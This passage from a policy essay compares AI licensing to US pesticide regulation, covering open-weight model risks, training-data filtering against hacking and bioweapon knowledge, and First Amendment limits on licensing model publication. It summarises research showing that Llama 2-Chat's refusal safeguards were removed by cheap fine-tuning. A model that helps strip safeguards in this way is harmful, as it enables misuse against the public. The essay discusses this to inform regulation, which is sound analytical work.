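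Rules for users have worked best in these cases when the user had something to lose and the harm was limited. Terminix changed its practices nationwide after prosecutors became involved. The methyl parathion sprayers kept spraying until investigators caught them, but EPA could clean the homes they had contaminated. Ng's approach may be enough for AI harms that money can repair, but it is much less convincing for a biological attack.

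That doesn't settle how many models are dangerous enough to need a licence. If evaluators can't tell which models would help with such an attack, a licensing system will either block useful models or approve dangerous ones. Supporters of upstream control therefore depend on better tests more than they suggest in their letters to Congress.

### Models that anyone can copy

People can cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, but most of the comparisons with FIFRA assume a product that stays roughly as the maker sold it. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish retrained Meta's Llama 2-Chat models using one graphics processor and less than $200 per model. The largest version then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests.

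A farmer can dilute a pesticide or mix it with fertiliser, but can't turn a weedkiller into a nerve poison with $200 of equipment. Pesticide makers can also recall unopened stock, as methyl parathion's manufacturers did. A developer can take down its own copy of an open-weight model, but copies on other people's computers keep working.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* addresses part of this problem by defining deployment to include giving a model to others to use, modify or copy, which brings open-weight release within the bill. It also counts later modifications towards the computing threshold, so a model stays covered after someone retrains it. But enforcing duties against a known developer is much easier than finding each person who has altered a copy, and some of them will be abroad.

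Models can also become more capable without anyone changing their parameters. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Tom Davidson and colleagues, 2023) examines methods such as giving a model tools, better prompts or a little extra training. It estimates that most of these improved performance on the relevant tasks as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and that some matched an increase of more than twentyfold. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

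A licence based on tests at release could therefore go out of date even if the model stayed the same. EPA's 15-year review cycle would be too slow. A regulator could instead require new tests whenever a developer adds a significant tool, or test the model with the best tools available and leave a margin for improvement. Neither approach would cover tools that other people later build for an open-weight model.

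Nobody can supervise the users of such a model, so the most promising control is built into the product. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from its training data. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

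The removal doubled the number of test tasks the model failed, which might make it less reliable for an attacker. But an attacker who upgraded from the previous model still got a far better tool. The previous model had scored only 33%. Without the removal, the new one would have scored 57.5 percentage points higher, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

Removing the material probably had a modest effect because hacking draws on ordinary programming, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. Dangerous biology may be easier to separate. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, tested this by filtering material about biological threats out of the training data for models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models did not readily regain the knowledge, even after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of the missing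 kind of text. The filtering did not harm their other abilities.

In the same experiment, the filtered models could still use the dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. The models were also small, so the benefit of filtering may not hold for larger ones that can infer more of what was removed.

Data filtering is closest to EPA's ban on second-generation poisons in household rat baits, because it removes the hazard before sale and doesn't depend on buyers behaving well. Both also remove something that legitimate users want. A security team that runs Kimi on its own computers, perhaps because it can't send confidential code to Anthropic, also gets the weaker version. Moonshot could offer vetted teams a fuller model, but if it gave them the weights, one leak would make that model available to everyone.

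### Licences and free speech

A US law that required permission to publish a model would also have to comply with the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from speaking until an official approves. No pesticide case in this comparison raised that problem, because pesticides don't express anything. A model is made of numbers, produces text and can itself be published, so a developer could at least argue that licensing it restricts speech.

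The closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint on his source code. That ruling is not binding, because the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the larger panel could do so. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not decide whether the export rules violated it.

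Free-speech protection for code has limits. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court accepted that code can be speech, but applied a less demanding test because the order was aimed at what the program did, not at any idea it expressed. A judge could apply the same reasoning to model weights, and the argument would be stronger because programmers read source code to learn from it, while hardly anyone reads billions of parameters. Developers might answer that researchers study weights, and that publishing them is how they share their work.

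Much could depend on whether a court follows *Bernstein* or *Corley*. If it treated publishing a model as protected speech, a system like FIFRA's would be hard to defend. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court said that a licensing board must prove that a film is unprotected, decide quickly and allow prompt review by a court. Under FIFRA the applicant has to supply the evidence, and EPA can take years to decide. If the court saw the licence as a rule about a product's function, Congress would have much more freedom, though the government would still have to show that the restriction served an important purpose and did not burden far more speech than necessary.

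Licensing is easier to defend under the First Amendment when a company sells access to a model on its own servers, because the law can regulate the service without forbidding anyone to publish. Rules about conduct are even easier to defend, because the First Amendment does not protect acts such as breaking into a bank's computers. The constitutional risk is therefore greatest for open-weight models, which also have the weakest controls on users.

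Required warnings can also raise free-speech problems, as one pesticide case shows. California tried to require a cancer warning on glyphosate products under a state law, Proposition 65. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that the state could not compel companies to give a scientifically disputed warning. A law that made AI developers warn users about a contested danger, such as losing control of a model, could face the same objection. Requiring developers to publish test results would be easier to justify, as long as the results were factual and the law did not dictate what to conclude from them.
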